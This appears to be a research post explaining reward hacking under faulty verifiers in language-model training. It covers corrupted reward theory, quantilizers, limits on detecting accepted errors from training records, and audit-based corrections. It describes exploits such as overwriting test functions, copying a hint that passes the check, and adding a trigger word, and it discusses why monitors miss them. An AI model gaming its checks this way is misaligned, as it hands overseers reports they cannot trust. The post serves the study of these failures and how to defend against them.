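Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In their model, the robot moves between states, such as standing in the shower or baking in the kitchen. Each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1, but the robot observes

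observed reward = *C<sub>s</sub>*(*R*(*s*))

The corruption function *C<sub>s</sub>* can differ from state to state. In an uncorrupted state it returns the true reward, and in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the truth.

Everitt and colleagues prove what they call a No Free Lunch theorem. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot's sensor reports 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes:

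| World | True reward for showering | True reward for baking | Observed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower sensor faulty | 0 | 0.8 | 1 and 0.8 |
| Mirror image | 1 | 0.2 | 1 and 0.8 |

The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. At every step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over 100 steps its two totals add up to 100 whatever it does. The best possible totals are 80 in the first world, by always baking, and 100 in its mirror image, by always showering. The robot therefore falls short of the best totals by 180 − 100 = 80 across the two worlds, so it loses at least 40 in one of them. Always showering loses 80 in the first world and always baking loses 80 in the second, which is the most it could lose in either. Dividing the time equally loses 40 in each.

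An agent gains surprisingly little from assuming that only a few states are corrupt and treating the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its prior beliefs. Everitt and colleagues construct a world that produces the same observations but in which that state is corrupt, and the agent's regret in that world is close to the maximum.

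### Choosing at random among good options

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings and ignores the risk of causing a crash. Jessica Taylor, of the same institute, proposed a more cautious kind of agent called a quantilizer, which ranks its options by score and picks one at random from the top share instead of always taking the best.

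Sampling from the top share *u* of a reference model's responses can make no response more than 1/*u* times as likely as it was. On the earlier hard prompt, the reference model uses an exploit 0.01% of the time and solves the problem 0.0001% of the time. Sampling from the top 1% raises these figures to 1% and 0.01%, and the other responses are failures. On the easy prompt, where honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, sampling from the top 20% gives about 0.05% exploits and 99.95% honest solutions. As with the KL optimum, the odds of an exploit relative to an honest solution stay the same as in the reference model.

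Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple quantilizer that visits all *n* states, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose at most *k* states are corrupt and *m* states reach the threshold. In the worst case, all *k* corrupt states are among the *m* and have a true reward of 0, so the average true reward is at least

δ(1 − *k*/*m*)

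A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer good states to dilute the corrupt ones. If high rewards are common enough that *m* is at least (1 − δ)*n*, the best threshold is 1 − √(*k*/*n*), which guarantees an average true reward of (1 − √(*k*/*n*))². The guaranteed average is 0.94 when 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.47 when 10% are.

They also ran a quantilizer in a small grid world. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizer averaged 0.77 with four goal tiles but only 0.05 with one. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the average with one goal tile to 0.38.

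The method therefore depends on good responses outnumbering corrupt ones near the top of the ranking. That is plausible on problems a model usually solves, but on hard problems most of the passing responses may be exploits. How responses are counted also matters, because if a model can word one exploit in a thousand ways, choosing at random among passing responses gives that exploit a thousand chances to be selected.

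### When accepted errors take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, studies the problem in language-model training and defines the hacked share as the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong. If *v* is the pass rate and *h* is the hacked share, accuracy is *v*(1 − *h*). Training raises *v* but can also raise *h*. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 45%, accuracy falls from 42% to 38.5%.

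Some change of policy can almost always raise the reward used in training while lowering the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a reward hackable. For example, a robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even if all three rooms matter equally. They prove that when every policy is allowed, including random ones, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

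Moya and colleagues work out when training actually increases the hacked share. Let *g*<sub>E</sub>, *g*<sub>C</sub> and *g*<sub>R</sub> be the directions in which the model's weights must move to raise the log-probability of accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses fastest. With exact gradient ascent, the weights move along

*v*(1 − *v*)[(*g*<sub>C</sub> − *g*<sub>R</sub>) + *h*(*g*<sub>E</sub> − *g*<sub>C</sub>)]

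The log-odds of an accepted error against a correct response rise fastest along *g*<sub>E</sub> − *g*<sub>C</sub>. Multiplying the two directions shows that the hacked share grows when

(*g*<sub>E</sub> − *g*<sub>C</sub>) · (*g*<sub>C</sub> − *g*<sub>R</sub>) + *h*‖*g*<sub>E</sub> − *g*<sub>C</sub>‖² > 0

They call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also pushes the model from correct responses toward accepted errors. This could happen if correct responses are neater than rejected ones and accepted errors are neater still. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with the hacked share, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are among the passes. An increase in the hacked share can therefore lead to further increases.

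In a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4*h*, so the hacked share should grow if it starts above 25%. When the hacked share started at 10%, accuracy rose along with the pass rate. When it started at 30%, accuracy rose at first and then fell, and at 50% accuracy fell throughout. When the researchers changed only the features of the rejected responses, so that leakage started at −3, a model with a hacked share of 30% kept improving.

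### Three limits on the training record

The next question is whether anyone could notice the problem from the training record. Moya and colleagues define the record broadly to include every prompt, response, verdict, weight and gradient, plus anything calculated from them.

Suppose a model must write a program that sorts a list, and none of the test lists contains a repeated number. Program A keeps repeated numbers, while program B removes them. Both pass every test, and the designer's intentions decide which is correct. Those intentions never enter the training loop, so with the same random choices, training would sample the same responses, give the same rewards and make the same updates whichever program was correct. Three limits follow from this:

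- **Detection.** Compare a designer who would accept either program with one who wants repeats kept. Accepted errors exist only in the second case, but the record is the same in both. Any alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are errors to find.
- **Identification.** Suppose a monitor knows that exactly one program is wrong. If it names B, it is right when the designer wants repeats kept and wrong when the designer wants them removed. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Guessing at random doesn't improve on this.
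- **Selective control.** This means making accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. An update that achieves it under one intention does the opposite under the other, so no method based on the record can guarantee it under both.

The table shows one such update.

| | Before | After | If repeats should stay | If repeats should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 40% | 50% | Correct, more common | Wrong, more common |
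| Program B | 20% | 15% | Wrong, less common | Correct, less common |
| Rejected programs | 40% | 35% | Wrong | Wrong |

A longer record from the same verifier wouldn't help, because it would also be identical in both cases. Caps, logarithms and changes to the advantage formula are all calculations on this record, so the third limit applies to them.

Arunkumar V measured a practical example of the second limit in an environment that can score explanations exactly. A verifier that checked only the outcome selected the less faithful explanation 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

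### Why regularization falls under the third limit

A KL penalty adds a reference model to the verifier, but that model is the same whichever program is correct, so the penalty can't be relied on to favor the correct one. If the KL divergence is *K*, the probability of an accepted error can differ from that under the reference model by at most √(*K*/2). Guaranteeing a change of no more than 10 percentage points with this bound therefore requires a divergence of at most 0.02. The earlier bound of 1/β ensures this only when β is at least 50, and at that strength the optimal policy would hardly learn anything.

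Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep rewards, has the same limitation. If a verifier accepts everything, the reward is flat and the penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues simulated this penalty and evaluated each run under two opposite definitions of correctness. Without the penalty, training was selective throughout under one definition and never under the other. With a strong penalty, it was never selective under the first definition and was selective less than a quarter of the time under the second.

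The theorem is consistent with the gains Ackermann and colleagues found on math problems, because it rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of correctness. Their theory assumes that true reward changes smoothly with the model's actions, and their experiments cover particular tasks.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorems assume that the verifier stays fixed during training, but in practice developers add tests when they notice a problem. A new test containing repeated numbers would separate programs A and B because it adds the developer's decision about what should happen to repeats, which the old verdicts didn't contain.

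They also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Dropping this assumption doesn't weaken the limits, since programs A and B could still swap roles, but it makes correct responses harder to protect. A method might replace accepted errors with accepted correct responses while suppressing a larger number of correct responses that the verifier rejects.

The strongest assumption is that a guarantee must hold no matter which responses are actually correct. It is also the easiest to question, because a designer usually knows more than the verifier's verdicts show. If no honest solution has any reason to overwrite the test function, the designer can rule out every definition of correctness that would allow it. A monitor can then flag overwritten tests without anyone checking individual solutions. Knowing only that exploits exist doesn't help in this way, because the designer still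 can't tell which responses are exploits.

Uncertain knowledge can also be useful. If nine in ten passing programs that edit a test file are cheating, penalizing such edits is right 90% of the time. The model may switch to a less familiar exploit, but the penalty may still be good enough. The same applies to assumptions built into a method, such as quantilization's assumption that exploits are rare among high-scoring options, though someone must establish separately that they hold.

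### Correcting the update with audits

An audit checks an accepted response against a more reliable source, which rules out every definition of correctness that disagrees with the result. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the update. They estimate, from the audited errors, the direction *d* in which the probability of an accepted error rises fastest. Moving against *d* makes accepted errors rarer, but it may also make correct responses rarer because they depend on the same weights.

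To avoid this, their projected audit correction removes the part of *d* that lies along the reward gradient *g*:

update = *g* − λ(*d* − ((*g* · *d*)/‖*g*‖²) *g*)

Here λ is the strength of the correction. The correction does not change how fast the pass rate rises, at least for a very small step. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction removes from errors goes to correct responses.

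For example, let *g* = (1, 0) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Without a correction, errors grow at a rate of 0.6 and correct responses at 0.4. The projection reduces *d* to (0, 0.8), so with λ = 1 errors change at a rate of 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04 and correct responses at 1.04. Even with a perfectly accurate audit, errors would still grow, though more slowly, if the audit's weight λ were below about 0.94.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the verifier checked only the last two of the twelve output digits. Every prompt included a hint that had the last two digits right but contained a mistake elsewhere, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses. The table gives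 average percentages over five runs on new prompts. The raw correction omits the projection.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, all passes audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Raw correction, all passes audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
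| Raw correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the passes took an average of 72 checks per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. Each detected error counted four times to compensate for the unaudited responses. The projection mainly saved time. After five rounds with full audits, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% with the raw correction alone, but their final accuracy was about the same.

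This test was favorable because the audits were always right and one kind of exploit, copying the hint, probably accounted for most errors, so the model could learn about nearly all of them from a few labels. In the simulations, the researchers audited a fixed set of responses instead of a fresh random sample, and many accepted errors remained when coverage was low. A trusted source can also be out of date. In Arunkumar V's environment, where a set of written rules determines the right decision, omitting one rule led to wrong decisions in 10.1% of all possible cases.

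Audits can also inform an ordinary reward penalty. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how best to use a limited number of audits. An exploit's advantage is largest when few other responses in its group pass, so they audited the groups with the fewest passes first. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the only pass in a group of eight is an exploit. Reducing the exploit's reward to 0 would make all eight rewards equal, so the group would have no effect on training. Their method instead gives the exploit −1, which changes its advantage from +2.65 to −2.65.

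Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, starting from a model that already cheated in about a quarter of its responses, with a budget for auditing 33% of the passing responses. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes reduced cheating to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training and used about twice as many checks. When detected exploits received only the same reward as a failure, choosing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than choosing at random. A designer therefore needs enough audits of the right groups, and a reward for detected exploits that is low enough to deter cheating.

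### Alternating with a trusted verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, in which a correct verifier replaced the faulty one on some training steps. With the correct verifier on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Runs in which the faulty verifier accepted any response containing "python" still collapsed, only slightly more slowly. Preventing that collapse required the correct verifier on every second step.

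This may be because a wrong answer containing "python" earns an average reward of 0.9 under the first schedule, where it passes on nine steps in ten, but only 0.5 under the second, where it passes on half. The models also did not adopt the exploit in the earlier experiment where the faulty verifier accepted only half of such answers. The comparison is rough because GRPO standardizes the rewards separately at each step.

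In most of the runs that alternation rescued, the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Once every response contained the trigger, the faulty verifier gave them all the same reward, so the models learned only on the steps with the correct verifier. Those steps rewarded solving the sums but did not penalize a harmless trigger. An exploit that replaces the work, such as overwriting the tests, is harder to combine with an honest solution.

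### Ensembles, monitors and parsers as sources of information

Methods that add a second check can get past the three limits, but only if the check adds new information about correctness. Everitt and colleagues give a precise condition for this in their model. Their robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile, so that it doesn't rely only on the faulty sensor in the shower. If at most *k* states distort what the robot observes, it can learn a state's true reward by observing that reward from one state known to be reliable, or by taking a majority vote among observations from more than 2*k* states, so three states are enough when one is faulty.

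An ensemble of verifiers would need a similar limit on how many members can be wrong about the same response. Kohli's nine frontier judges don't satisfy this condition, because all nine sometimes made the same mistake.

Monitors bring in knowledge through their training examples or instructions. Building the probe in *Steering RL Training*, for example, required knowing which of its training examples were exploits.

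Stricter parsing helps when a rule reflects what counts as an answer, as a ban on hedging does. But a rule that rejects 45° because the reference is written as π/4 adds no information about correctness.
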